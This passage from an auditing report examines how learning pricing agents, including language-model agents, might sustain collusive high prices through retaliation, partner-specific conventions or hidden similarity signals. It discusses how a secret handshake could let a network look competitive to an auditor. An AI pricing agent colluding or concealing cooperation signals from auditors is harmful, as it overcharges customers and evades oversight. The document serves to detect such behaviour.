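Charging p leads to the situation (p, r(s)), so the calculation includes the partner's later reactions. The auditor starts with a guess for each of the 225 values and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The gain from the best plan is the value at the pair's usual prices minus what the agent's own policy earns from there.

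| | Forced one-period cut | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial deviation | The agent returns to its own policy | The agent does whatever earns most |
| 1,024 pairs | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs | Gains 17.5% on average |
| Five pairs trained to the original stopping rule | Unprofitable in all five | Gains 10.4% on average |

The one-period cut gained the agent an average of 0.035 immediately and lost it 0.208 afterwards, a net loss of 0.173, or roughly 3% of its discounted profit. Yet only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing an exact best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

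An example with three prices shows how both results can hold. Suppose firm A always charges the high price. Firm B does the same, except that if A undercuts it while it is charging the high price, B charges the middle price once and then returns to the high price, whatever A does in the meantime.

If an experimenter forces A to charge the middle price, A earns 0.410 instead of 0.337. In the next period, A returns to the high price while B charges the middle one, so A earns only 0.220. The pair passes the impulse-response test because B reacts, the cut lowers A's overall profit by about 0.04, and both firms return to the high price.

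But A could charge the middle price whenever B is at the high price, and the low price whenever B is at the middle one. It would then alternate between 0.410 and 0.310, and its discounted profit would be 7% higher than if it never undercut. The forced cut lost money mainly because A went straight back to the high price and let B undercut it.

The original paper seems to contradict the audit. It reports best responses in about half of its runs and an average loss of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that 0.2% as the gain, measured only at the usual prices, from improving a single move and then returning to the old policy. On that reading, the figure would not include the gain from a plan that leaves those prices and keeps deviating.

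On this reading, both results can be right. The original paper also reports an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 situations, and a plan that collects many gains of that size could reach 10% or more. If the original calculation did allow for complete plans, however, the two results conflict. Both teams published their code, so someone could run the same calculation on both sets of policies.

The gap between 17.5% and 10.4% suggests that part of the profitable opportunity comes from stopping training too early. Five pairs are too few to show how much of it would remain in a large sample trained to the original standard.

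### Whom the reaction deters

A reaction that fails to deter the best plan may still have kept prices high during training. When an agent experiments at random in 2% of periods, it rarely does so twice in a row, so nearly all its late experiments are single departures followed by a return to its usual policy. The impulse-response test imitates this pattern. If those experiments lose money, the agent has no reason to change its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help keep prices high in this way, but deny that it would deter an opponent that plans several moves ahead.

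They suggest that the agents are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's expectations are correct for the prices that occur and nothing tests its expectations about other prices. As exploration fades, the agents gain little experience away from their usual path. In the original experiment, random exploration alone updated each cell about 20 times on average. But many of those updates came early, when the rival was also choosing prices largely at random, so they would be a poor guide to the rival's final policy.

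If this explanation is right, spreading the same amount of training over more prices should weaken coordination. The price-based Collusion Index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. This result doesn't rule out punishment, because a punishment scheme would also be harder to learn in a larger table.

Nearly all of these pairs lack a punishment scheme under the strict definition, which requires every deviation to be unprofitable. Their reaction does make most forced one-period price cuts unprofitable, and it may have stabilised prices during learning. An auditor can report those findings but shouldn't call the reaction a credible threat without checking longer deviations.

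### Does the strategy graph show punishment?

Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied the same kind of Q-learning policies with 15 prices, and they describe the bottlenecks in their graphs as a "topological signature of reward and punishment". This conflicts with the audit's conclusion, but the measurements are compatible. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured whether pairs with stronger bottlenecks earn higher profits, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured whether an agent could earn more by departing from its policy. A pair can have a strong bottleneck and still be vulnerable to a well-planned undercut.

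The conflict is over what a bottleneck means. A collusive equilibrium requires a punishing detour, but finding one doesn't prove that a pair is in equilibrium. In 1,023 of the audit's 1,024 learned pairs, at least one agent could gain by changing its policy, so the reasoning that links bottlenecks to deterrence in exact equilibria doesn't apply to them.

For a pair of small tables, the best-response calculation is therefore the stronger test of deterrence, and the graph is more useful for finding responses to examine. Calculating both for the same pairs would help to settle the disagreement, but neither study reports this comparison. If pairs with stronger bottlenecks left less profit for a planning opponent, that would support Eschenbaum and Meylahn's interpretation.

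### Testing with an adversary

An auditor who can't solve for the best response exactly can build an opponent that searches for one. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) trained a pricing agent against another learner, froze it, and put it in a market with an opponent that had no access to the agent's table. The opponent tried different prices, recorded the agent's responses as a graph, and searched the graph for the most profitable sequence of prices.

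The attacker earned 0.363 per period against the algorithm of Calvano and colleagues, while the frozen agent earned 0.229. The attacker needed 1,451 steps to guarantee finding its best sequence from any starting point. It left the agent with no profit when tested against two other algorithms. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that a smart opponent could do very little to exploit their trained agents. This experiment suggests otherwise, although it used different costs and prices.

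The attacker could also aim to raise both firms' profits, so that the victim would have no reason to replace its software. Rocher and colleagues report a profit of 0.255 for each firm in that case. This is odd, because they say the attacker was maximising the average of the two profits, and the purely selfish strategy gave a higher average of 0.296. Still, the experiment shows that a market can have high prices without both agents having learned to support them, because one firm may be steering the other's frozen policy.

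If an attacker finds a profitable plan, the auditor knows that the policy doesn't deter that plan, but if it finds none, a better attacker might still succeed. Either result applies only while the policy stays frozen. When Rocher and colleagues let the victim retrain, it recovered its profits, and repeated rounds of attack and retraining gradually lowered profits overall.

### Neural networks and language models

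Frick found the reward-punishment pattern in every neural-network run that reached equilibrium play. It also appeared in about 20% of the runs where the tested deviation was profitable. In those runs the punishment was too weak to deter the deviation, and more training didn't strengthen it. So an auditor of a neural network can't infer that a punishment deters deviation from the shape of the price response either.

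*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies the test to language models. When the prompt told pricing agents built on Qwen3-8B to answer a price cut with one period at the Nash price, the test detected the punishment: the rival's price fell by 1.72 for each unit of the cut, and the cut lost money. An untrained smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, charged far more than the monopoly price and earned only 13% of the Nash profit. It did not respond to its rival's cuts, so its high prices came from bad pricing rather than punishment.

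The same study also trained the small model by reinforcement learning against an opponent that copied its last move. Agents trained to maximize future as well as current profit learned to hold the monopoly price, while agents trained only on current profit undercut to the Nash price. But when the trained agents played copies of themselves, only an agent that had trained against a cheater responded to a 10% price cut by lowering its own price. An agent can therefore learn to cooperate with an opponent that retaliates without learning to retaliate itself.

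## Does the strategy belong to the network or to the group it trained in?

Most impulse-response tests leave each agent with the partner it trained with, so they can't show how it would behave with other partners. If a network learned a strategy for keeping prices high, the strategy should also work with new partners, whereas a convention shared only with its training partner won't.

Rematching tests whether a strategy belongs to the network or to the group it trained in. The auditor takes one agent from each of two separate training runs, has them play each other, and compares the result with what each achieved with its own partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso borrow their terms from experimental economics, where a "partner" design keeps the same people together and a "stranger" design regroups them. They compare testing an agent only with its training partner to checking a statistical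 model on the data used to fit it.

### Why learning must be off

If rematched agents keep learning, high prices at the end could come from the policies they had before the swap or from what they learned after it. Freezing the policies at the swap rules out later learning.

In the original rematch, Calvano and colleagues switched off random exploration but let the agents keep updating their tables. The profit-based Collusion Index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. With exploration switched back on, it recovered completely. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the recovery at roughly 40,000 periods, or about 14 months at one price every 15 minutes. The initial drop suggests that coordination was mostly specific to the pair that trained together, but the recovery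 is better evidence about the learning algorithm than about the policies the agents started with.

If the agents will keep learning in the market, the auditor should also run the rematch with learning on and report separately how long recovery takes. A language model is harder to freeze because it adapts to the earlier rounds in its prompt even when its weights are fixed. The auditor can clear that history between matches, but clearing it during a match would change the task.

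### Frozen agents among strangers

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran the rematch with learning turned off. They trained 250 pairs of Q-learning agents at each of eight unit costs between 1 and 1.7, using the pricing game's demand formula and a grid of 20 prices. With their training partners, the agents reached an average profit index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost. With agents from other pairs that had the same cost, they earned about the Nash profit on average, and playing for longer didn't raise their profit.

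Changing the rival's cost also disrupted coordination. Eschenbaum and colleagues raised product quality along with cost, which kept the Nash and monopoly profits the same, so the agents only needed to shift their prices along the grid. The index was still 72% lower on average than in training. The remaining 28% isn't good evidence of coordination, because the higher scores came mainly from the lower-cost firm's high profits.

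The largest test used the agents from the deterrence audit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them at random 2,000 times and found that the price-based index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which means the average price fell from about 1.775 to 1.53. Prices ended up below the Nash level in 7.4% of matchings.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that nothing carried over to the new pairs. That seems right about the coordination, but training still affected how the agents priced. The 15 permitted prices are centred on about 1.70, so pairs of random tables would score about 0.5 on average. The rematched agents priced much lower than random tables would. Training must have taught them to answer many unfamiliar situations with low prices, whether as a remnant of punishment or as ordinary undercutting.

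Pairing agents whose original partnerships had settled on the same price hardly helped, with an average index of 0.138. However, if both runs had settled on exactly the same fixed pair of prices, a mixed pair that starts there must stay there, since each agent still makes its usual choice in that situation. The average is low because it covers all 225 starting situations, and most of the others lead elsewhere. The new pair therefore usually doesn't return to the shared price after a disturbance.

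Eschenbaum and colleagues describe two mixed pairs of networks drawn from pairs that had converged to the same high price. They report that neither mixed pair's outcomes included that price. This is hard to explain if the policies were frozen, unless the original prices differed slightly. Either way, an auditor should start some matches at the prices in the market log and others elsewhere, because the two kinds of start can lead to opposite conclusions.

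### Overfitting to a partner

A model overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't hold in new data. In co-training, much of an agent's data comes from its partner's moves, so the agent can overfit to that partner.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this called joint policy correlation. The researcher repeats the same training several times with different random seeds, then plays every first agent against every second agent. The results fill a square table, with the original pairs on the diagonal and the rematched pairs everywhere else. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss is

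loss = (D − O)/D

In a simple game of laser tag, where two agents score points by hitting each other with a beam, the loss after rematching was 34.2%. Games that needed little coordination showed no such loss. Tagging an opponent isn't collusion, so the loss shows only that the agents had adapted to particular partners.

The size of the loss also depends on which quantity the table records. The 80% loss in the deterrence audit is in the Collusion Index, which measures only the agents' gains above the competitive level. If both firms charged the average price throughout, their total profit would fall by only about 23%. The 80% and 34.2% figures therefore do not show that pricing agents overfit more than laser-tag agents.

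A large loss doesn't show that the agents lack a punishment scheme, either. Take the game with three prices and suppose that three training runs produced these pairs:

- In run 1, both agents charge the high price after (high, high) or (low, low), and the low price otherwise.
- In run 2, both charge the high price after (high, high), and the low price otherwise.
- In run 3, both charge the middle price after (middle, middle) or (low, low), and the low price otherwise.

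All three pairs are equilibria in which punishment deters undercutting. Their profit indices, averaged over the nine starting situations, are:

| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent from run 1** | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Agent from run 2** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Agent from run 3** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The loss is about 60%, even though every agent came from a pair with a working punishment scheme. When an agent from run 1 meets one from run 2, they can hold the high price indefinitely if they both start there. From any other start, they alternate between (low, low) and (high, low). The run 1 agent repeatedly raises its price, which would restart cooperation if the run 2 agent matched it, but the run 2 agent always stays low. In this cycle, the run 1 agent earns less than the Nash profit.

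The agents from run 2 score only 0.1 with their own partners, because in eight of the nine starting situations they end up at the low price permanently. An auditor should therefore test the original pair from the same starting situations as the rematched pairs. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a drop caused by a new starting situation for an effect of the new partner.

### Agents that see only their own price

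Eschenbaum and colleagues reasoned that the agents overfit because they could learn peculiar responses in so many situations. They retrained them with less information, letting each agent see its own last price but not its rival's. High profits then appeared mainly in the markets with higher costs. Where they appeared, they barely changed when the agents were rematched, and starting from random prices made little difference. Letting the rematched agents keep learning reduced their profits.

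Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion and argue that simpler policies generalise better. There is also a more mechanical explanation. A frozen agent that sees only its own last price follows the same sequence of prices from a given start, whatever its rival does. If all the agents in a market tend to settle on high prices, a new pair of them will too.

These agents cannot punish a rival, though they could have learned the self-punishment that Courthoud described. An agent that always charges 1.925 would also pass a rematch against agents it did not train with, if they did the same. Passing a rematch therefore shows that an agent's pricing habit persists in a new group, but not that its prices depend on what other agents do.

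### Strangers that can adapt

Real firms would probably not leave a failing policy frozen for long. Luo and colleagues therefore studied agents that had not trained together and had limited time to adapt. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the policies by how much each earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent playing the best response to it. "Colluding" policies did well with their partners but were easy to exploit. "Robust colluding" policies did well on both measures. "Less colluding" policies did poorly with their partners and moderately well against a best response.

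Each firm in the experiment chooses a kind of policy and a learning speed. Luo and colleagues call this choice the meta-game, and look for equilibria in which neither firm would do better by choosing differently. They exclude matches between an agent and its training partner. The main version runs for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if firms set a price every 15 minutes.

Without any adaptation, most of the strangers in a small sample of 12 pairs earned less than the competitive profit. Average prices can still be above the Nash level in this case, because a firm that charges much more than its rival sells very little. With adaptation and equal costs of 1, the meta-game had an equilibrium in which both firms chose a colluding policy with fast learning and reached a profit index of about 0.70. Another equilibrium, which mixed colluding and robust policies, reached about 0.50.

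Most of the coordination behind these scores could have come from learning after the agents met, rather than from a collusive strategy that the policies already contained and that needed only a little adjustment. Agents that began with random tables and the same fast learning reached about 0.65 when they played each other. The random agents did badly because most of the trained policies could exploit them, not because they lacked such a strategy.

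The outcome also depended on the conditions:

- With only 3,000 rounds, firms mostly chose robust policies that learned slowly, and there was less collusion.
- Agents whose tables started with low estimates of future profit were less inclined to adapt towards cooperation, and this also reduced collusion.
- When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, the cheaper firm chose less-colluding policies and collusion no longer persisted.

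The result for unequal costs differs from that of Calvano and colleagues, who found an index of about 0.76 when one firm's cost was half the other's. Their agents trained together with identical learning settings, whereas Luo and colleagues let each firm choose what suited it. However, the equilibria Luo and colleagues found depend on which choices they offered. When they allowed only colluding and robust policies with five similar learning speeds, the firms settled on robust policies and the index was around 0.40. Each firm in the model also knows its rival's cost, which real firms may not.

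Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with upper confidence bound (UCB) learning, which favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. The UCB agents colluded more with one another than the Q-learning agents did, but they were easier to exploit. A Q-learning agent with a random starting table was a best response to most of the UCB agents.

### When the strategy is in the prompt

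Luo and colleagues also tested pricing agents built on GPT-5 mini, in a game with four prices and 50 rounds. They put records of earlier games in the model's prompt and did not train it further. One agent's prompt included a history of play against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and instructions to predict its rival and adapt. Another agent's prompt included a history of play against a robust Q-learning policy, without strategic instructions. Both agents earned close to the monopoly profit when they played each other or another agent of the same kind.

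An agent with no history mostly charged the competitive price unless the game started with high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, 2024) reported collusion between language-model pricing agents. Luo and colleagues couldn't reproduce the collusion with similar prompts, because the original models were no longer available and they had to use newer ones.

In these experiments, the cooperative behaviour depended on text outside the model's weights. The agent with the tit-for-tat history could restore cooperation after long periods of competition, though only with some opponents. An auditor who received only the model could match it with dozens of new opponents and see competitive prices every time. To test the deployed agent, the auditor would also need its instructions and any history it carried from one market to the next.

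### What to conclude from a rematch

If coordination collapses with a new partner, the auditor can conclude that it depended on the training partner, but this doesn't clear a network that will be deployed with that partner. Suppose a software company trains two pricing agents together and sells one to each of two competing petrol stations. Both agents may price competitively with every unfamiliar agent the auditor tries, but drivers will still pay the high prices that the two learned to charge together. The test with the training partner is therefore the one that matters for this market.

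A collapse suggests a way to disrupt coordination. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that new entrants, rotation of agents or retraining would break it up among frozen policies. If the agents keep learning, the disruption may be temporary, but they would have to relearn at live prices and bear any losses while they did.

If a network still coordinates with networks it did not train with, it may have learned a general strategy, or the other networks may share its design. Firms that train separately can still use the same algorithm, price grid and description of the market. Eschenbaum and colleagues think such similarities are the main danger, since pricing specialists at rival firms may know enough about each other's work to choose similar designs without training their agents together.

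The auditor can tell these explanations apart by repeating the rematch with strangers of a different design and forcing one of them to cut its price. If the network's response makes undercutting unprofitable for several kinds of stranger, its strategy probably depends on how others behave. If it charges the same high price regardless, it has a habit of overpricing.

### Choosing strangers without a training record

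An auditor who doesn't know which agents the network trained with could accidentally test it with one of them, or with a later version of one. The safest test partners are agents that the auditor trains from scratch, because they can't have been part of the original training. Agents bought from other suppliers make the test more realistic, but they may have trained with the network or be derived from the same model.

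The strangers should be able to coordinate with their own training partners, since agents that never coordinate would make any network look competitive. The auditor can train them in groups and check that each group reaches high prices. At first, the strangers should have the same costs and permitted prices as the firms in the real market, so that if prices collapse, an unfamiliar environment isn't the cause. The auditor can then vary the learning algorithm, the starting values, the information each agent receives and, finally, the costs.

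Tests against scripted opponents take less compute, but their results need careful interpretation. Against nine such opponents, the agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had an average price index of 0.155, and even an opponent that always charged the monopoly price raised it only to 0.22. Undercutting that opponent is sensible, so this isn't a failure to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is a better test because it rewards cooperation, provided the match starts at a high price.

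For a small table, the auditor can also compute the partner that would earn the most against the network, as Luo and colleagues did to find their robust policies. If this partner keeps prices high, the network's own policy gives others a reason to cooperate. This test doesn't require a sample of partners the network didn't train with, but it assumes a partner that knows the network's policy perfectly.

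To measure how much performance drops with strangers, the auditor also needs to know how the network performed with its original partner. If the other firm won't hand over its agent, the auditor can get that figure from the market log, as long as the same versions were running at the time. Testing more strangers helps more than playing more rounds with each one, because two frozen agents soon repeat the same behavior. If none of 60 independently trained strangers coordinates with the network, the auditor can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 strangers of that kind would.

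The auditor should report the individual matches as well as the average. A network that competes with 59 agents and immediately coordinates with one may have found a former partner. Luo and colleagues saw profit indices above 0.80 with little or no adaptation when they reunited agents that had trained together, and they suggest that such patterns could help identify prior coordination. However, they saw the same pattern with agents that had never trained together but started from identical random tables.

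## Cooperation with copies and with bearers of a signal

A network that cooperates with any partner resembling it can coordinate with one it has never met, without exchanging messages. A test that pairs the network with strangers would miss this strategy if none of them resembled it closely enough.

### Green beards

The idea comes from biology, where W. D. Hamilton described it in 1964 and Richard Dawkins gave it the image of a green beard in 1976. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as a gene with three properties: it gives its bearer a visible trait, such as a green beard; it makes the bearer help anyone who has the trait; and nobody without the gene can have the trait. Such a gene can spread even though helping leaves the bearer worse off, because the help goes to another copy of the gene. If one bearer gives up 1 unit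 of food so that another gains 3, the two bearers together have 2 more units than before.

Relatives also help each other, but they share genes throughout the genome because they share ancestors. Two green-bearded strangers are closely related only at the beard gene and the genes near it (Gardner and West, 2010, *Greenbeards*). By analogy, two networks could share a rule for cooperating and have little else in common.

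Dawkins thought such genes improbable, according to India Environment Portal's *Killer genes, green beards*. The first plausible case came from the red fire ant. Keller and Ross (1998), in *Selfish genes*, studied colonies with several queens, in which every egg-laying queen carries one copy each of two versions of a gene, B and b. They removed young queens from their colonies for three days, then returned them. Workers attacked 61% of the 90 younger queens with two copies of B and 10 of the 11 older ones, but none of the 618 queens that carried b. Uninterrupted attacks killed the queen within 15 minutes.

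The attackers tended to carry b themselves. Around the attacked queens, 79% of workers had it, compared with 66% around queens that the workers left alone. Keller and Ross think the true difference is larger, because they couldn't distinguish the attackers from the other workers nearby. To test whether workers with b are simply more aggressive, they introduced ants of another species. Workers with b were not overrepresented among those that attacked the intruders.

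In the experiment most useful to an auditor, Keller and Ross changed only the signal. They rubbed randomly chosen workers against BB or Bb queens and returned the workers to the nest. Nestmates killed four of the ten workers that smelled of a BB queen and none of the ten that smelled of a Bb queen. The samples were small, but rubbing can't change a worker's genes, so the nestmates must have been reacting to the smell.

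The b version never spreads to every ant, because ants with two copies of it die young. Keller and Ross suggest that this is why it could be detected. A green-beard gene without this harmful effect would spread until every ant had it, leaving no ants to treat differently. Likewise, if every agent in a market is a copy of one network, the log contains no outsiders for comparison.

### The secret handshake and its mimics

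Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) applies similar reasoning to strategies in a population. Take a prisoner's dilemma that each pair plays once. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. Everyone defects until a mutant appears that sends a costless signal, cooperates with others that send it, and defects against the rest. This is the secret handshake. The table gives what the agent in each row earns:

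| | Against a silent defector | Against a handshaker | Against a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent defector**: sends no signal, always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Handshaker**: signals, cooperates only with signallers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Mimic**: signals, always defects | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Let *h* be the share of handshakers in the population and *m* the share of mimics. If agents meet at random, their average earnings are

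silent defector = 1

handshaker = 1 + 2h − m

mimic = 1 + 4h

Without mimics, handshakers earn more than defectors, however rare the handshakers are. At 1% of the population, handshakers average 1.02, and they lose nothing against defectors because they defect against them too. But a mimic always earns more than a handshaker. Once there are more than twice as many mimics as handshakers, the handshakers earn less than the silent defectors and cooperation collapses. Robson concluded that a population can reach the better outcome of this game temporarily but not permanently.

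The result is different in a coordination game. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both follow a good convention, 1 each if both follow a bad one, and nothing if they mismatch. Handshakers follow the good convention with one another and the bad one with everybody else. A mimic that sent the signal and then followed the bad convention would get 0 instead of 2, so mimicry has no advantage and the good convention lasts. Robson thought the same argument made cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where retaliation can protect it. The pricing game is also repeated, so a signal could move two firms from low prices to high ones, and a punishment scheme could keep them there after the signal had stopped having an effect.

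Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, modeled what happens after mimics displace the handshakers. Sending the signal can lower a player's payoff in their model, and with the handshakers gone, it no longer brings mimics any benefit. Defectors who don't signal then do better, and a group with a new handshake can start the cycle again. Wiseman and Yilankaya calculated that cooperation occurs half the time as mutations become very rare. In the published version, they claim only that it occurs for some positive fraction of the time.

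In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026), 1,800 simulated agents each chose among 100 signals with different costs and inherited a rule for responding to every signal. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperation survived but didn't take over, and in most meetings one agent cooperated while the other defected. A signal spread when it drew cooperation from others, then lost its value as exploiters adopted it, and another replaced it. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, nearly everyone ended up cooperating and the population settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals.

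The signals in these simulations get their meaning only from how agents respond to them. A frozen network would keep responding to whatever signal worked when its training stopped, even if none of its current partners send it.

### Seeing how alike two agents are

A handshake is easy to exploit because an agent can copy the signal without copying the strategy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if two players can freely choose a label as well as a strategy, both always defect in every Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They therefore studied a signal that depends on the strategies themselves. Each player submits a policy, which receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are and then chooses an action. A policy that defects where the other would cooperate therefore differs measurably from it.

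In the main example, cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives the defector 1. Each policy has a threshold θ. It receives a number, which is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than θ. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each get 3.

Now suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount *x*. It defects in a share 2x of games, because its threshold has fallen by x and the number it sees has risen by x. The other player's threshold hasn't moved, so it defects in a share x of games. The first player's payoff becomes

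3 × (1 − x) + 1 × 2x = 3 − x

Lowering the threshold by 0.1 therefore reduces its payoff from 3 to 2.9. If cooperating gives the other player G instead of 3, lowering the threshold by x gives a payoff of G − (G − 2)x, which is a loss whenever G is greater than 2. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, with thresholds so low that even exact copies defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some measure of difference makes an outcome an equilibrium whenever that outcome gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. A measure with only two values is enough. Programs that can read each other's entire source code achieve the same set of outcomes. The set includes lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time.

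The other theorem narrows this down for symmetric games in which each player's action adds separately to both payoffs. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for exact copies, and reveal little once the difference is large. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both.

An older proposal is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would stop two such programs from cooperating. He also recalls a tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway, as a mimic does.

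Learning to cooperate on the basis of similarity is harder for networks. Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5, and trained two neural networks in turn, each to score as high as possible against the other. All 26 runs that started from random weights failed, with an average score of −5.26. Defecting is the best response to an opponent that doesn't yet reward similarity, so training doesn't push either network to start cooperating on that basis.

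Before training against each other, the networks were each trained to do well against an exact copy of themselves and against random networks. They cooperated almost fully after this preparation, but partly unlearned cooperation when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average score was −2.77. A learning method that takes account of the opponent's learning sometimes succeeded without the preparation, but changing only the random seed could make it fail.

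These results make it unlikely that two networks would find this strategy by chance while each learned only to maximise its own reward. A large language model has a different starting point, because its training text already includes arguments for cooperating with agents similar to oneself.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, favours defection because defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If the copy is certain to make the same choice, it favours cooperation, because an agent that cooperates can expect 1 and an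 agent that defects can expect 0.

Language models complicate this argument because they choose their words partly at random. Two copies have the same probability of cooperating but can still give different answers. A model that knew it cooperates 70% of the time would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, so both theories would recommend defection. Evidential theory still favours defection if the model considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. Choosing to cooperate would raise its estimate of the probability that the copy cooperates to only two-thirds, for an expected payoff of 0.33, while defecting would have an expected payoff of 0.67.

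In August 2026, researchers reported training Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of this game. In one version, two market stallholders each decide whether to hold or cut their price. In others, the model names a colour or writes a haiku, and the score depends on a single feature of the answer. In some versions, a lone defector scored 10 points instead of 2. The prompts avoided terms such as "prisoner" and "defect", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

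For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 answers, and the researchers scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Training then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. If *k* of the 16 answers cooperate and the temptation is 2, the scores are

defecting answer = 2k/15

cooperating answer = (2k − 17)/15

A defecting answer scores 17/15, or about 1.13, more than a cooperating one, whatever the value of k. Training therefore favours defection in every mixed group, although a group that always cooperates earns 1 per answer and a group that always defects earns nothing. The printed answers to the market-stall prompt held the price at the first step and halfway through training. By the last of the 70 steps, Kimi's answer was to cut the price, on the grounds that a cut would earn more whatever the other stall did.

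Kimi's stated views changed too. Across 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked which theory is correct. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and two changed the other way. Only three of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, so the change extended beyond the game Kimi was trained on.

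The researchers also tested whether training had made Kimi hostile to an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating with copies, because it had become scornful of the forum during an early run. They found no general hostility, and even the untrained model was sometimes scornful when it argued for the causal theory. Kimi's answers also depended on how a question was framed. When asked directly whether cooperating in the twin game is irrational, it answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training.

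The researchers claim only that this effect is possible. They chose a simple setting so that it would be easy to produce, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training, where the pressure towards defection may be weaker and noisier. They compare Kimi only before and after training. A second model trained for as long on an unrelated game would help show how much of the change came from playing against copies.

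### Testing whether likeness matters

If an auditor gives two copies of a network the market-stall prompt and both hold their price, they may be cooperating because they are copies, or the network may hold its price against anyone. If each copy independently holds its price with probability *p*, they give the same answer with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.9 that is 82%, and two unrelated networks with the same *p* would match just as often. Agreement between copies is therefore evidence only that their answers are correlated, not that they cooperate because they are copies.

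We can extend the earlier description of a policy to action = π(c, h, s), where c is outside conditions, h is what other agents have done, and s is whatever the network can tell about its partner's similarity to itself. To find out whether similarity matters, the auditor has to vary s and keep the payoffs and everything else the same.

In a game played once, the network's only information about its partner is the description in the prompt, so the auditor doesn't need to run a partner. The auditor could describe the other stall's owner as a copy of the same model in one version of the prompt and as a model from a different developer in another. If the network holds its price in 90% of answers to both versions, it tends to hold prices whichever partner is described. Rates of 90% for one version and 20% for the other would show that its cooperation depends on whether the partner is described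 as a copy. With 100 answers to each version, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance.

The network may not rely on the description. When agents exchange messages, it might recognise its own writing style. The auditor could test this by transferring the cue, as in the ant experiment. The network would rewrite a stranger's messages in its own style, and the stranger would rewrite the network's, without changing what the messages propose. If cooperation follows the style, the network is responding to the signal rather than the offer.

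A change in behaviour could still mean either that the network favours partners like itself (a green-beard disposition) or that it cooperates only because similar partners do the same. Oesterheld and colleagues separate these explanations with a choice in which one agent keeps 1 unit or gives 3 to its partner, and the partner decides nothing. An agent with a green-beard disposition gives to a partner like itself, while an agent of the second kind keeps the unit because it gets nothing in return for giving. The auditor can offer the network this choice with both descriptions of the partner.

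If the descriptions make no difference, likeness may still matter. The network may not have treated the prompt as true, or it may respond to a different signal.

### When the auditor doesn't know the signal

A handshaker defects against anyone who doesn't send the signal, just as a silent defector does. A network with a secret handshake can therefore compete with every stranger in a rematch and look harmless.

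The auditor could try all 100 signals in the simulations of Abolhasani and colleagues. But if the signal is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and the signal might instead be a turn of phrase or a sequence of prices.

A handshaker has to send the signal as well as recognise it, so the auditor can narrow the search by examining the network's own output. If the network competes with strangers but cooperates with its own copy, the auditor can alter the copy's messages or opening prices one piece at a time until cooperation stops. The auditor can also replay messages and prices from the market log, which may contain a former partner's signal.

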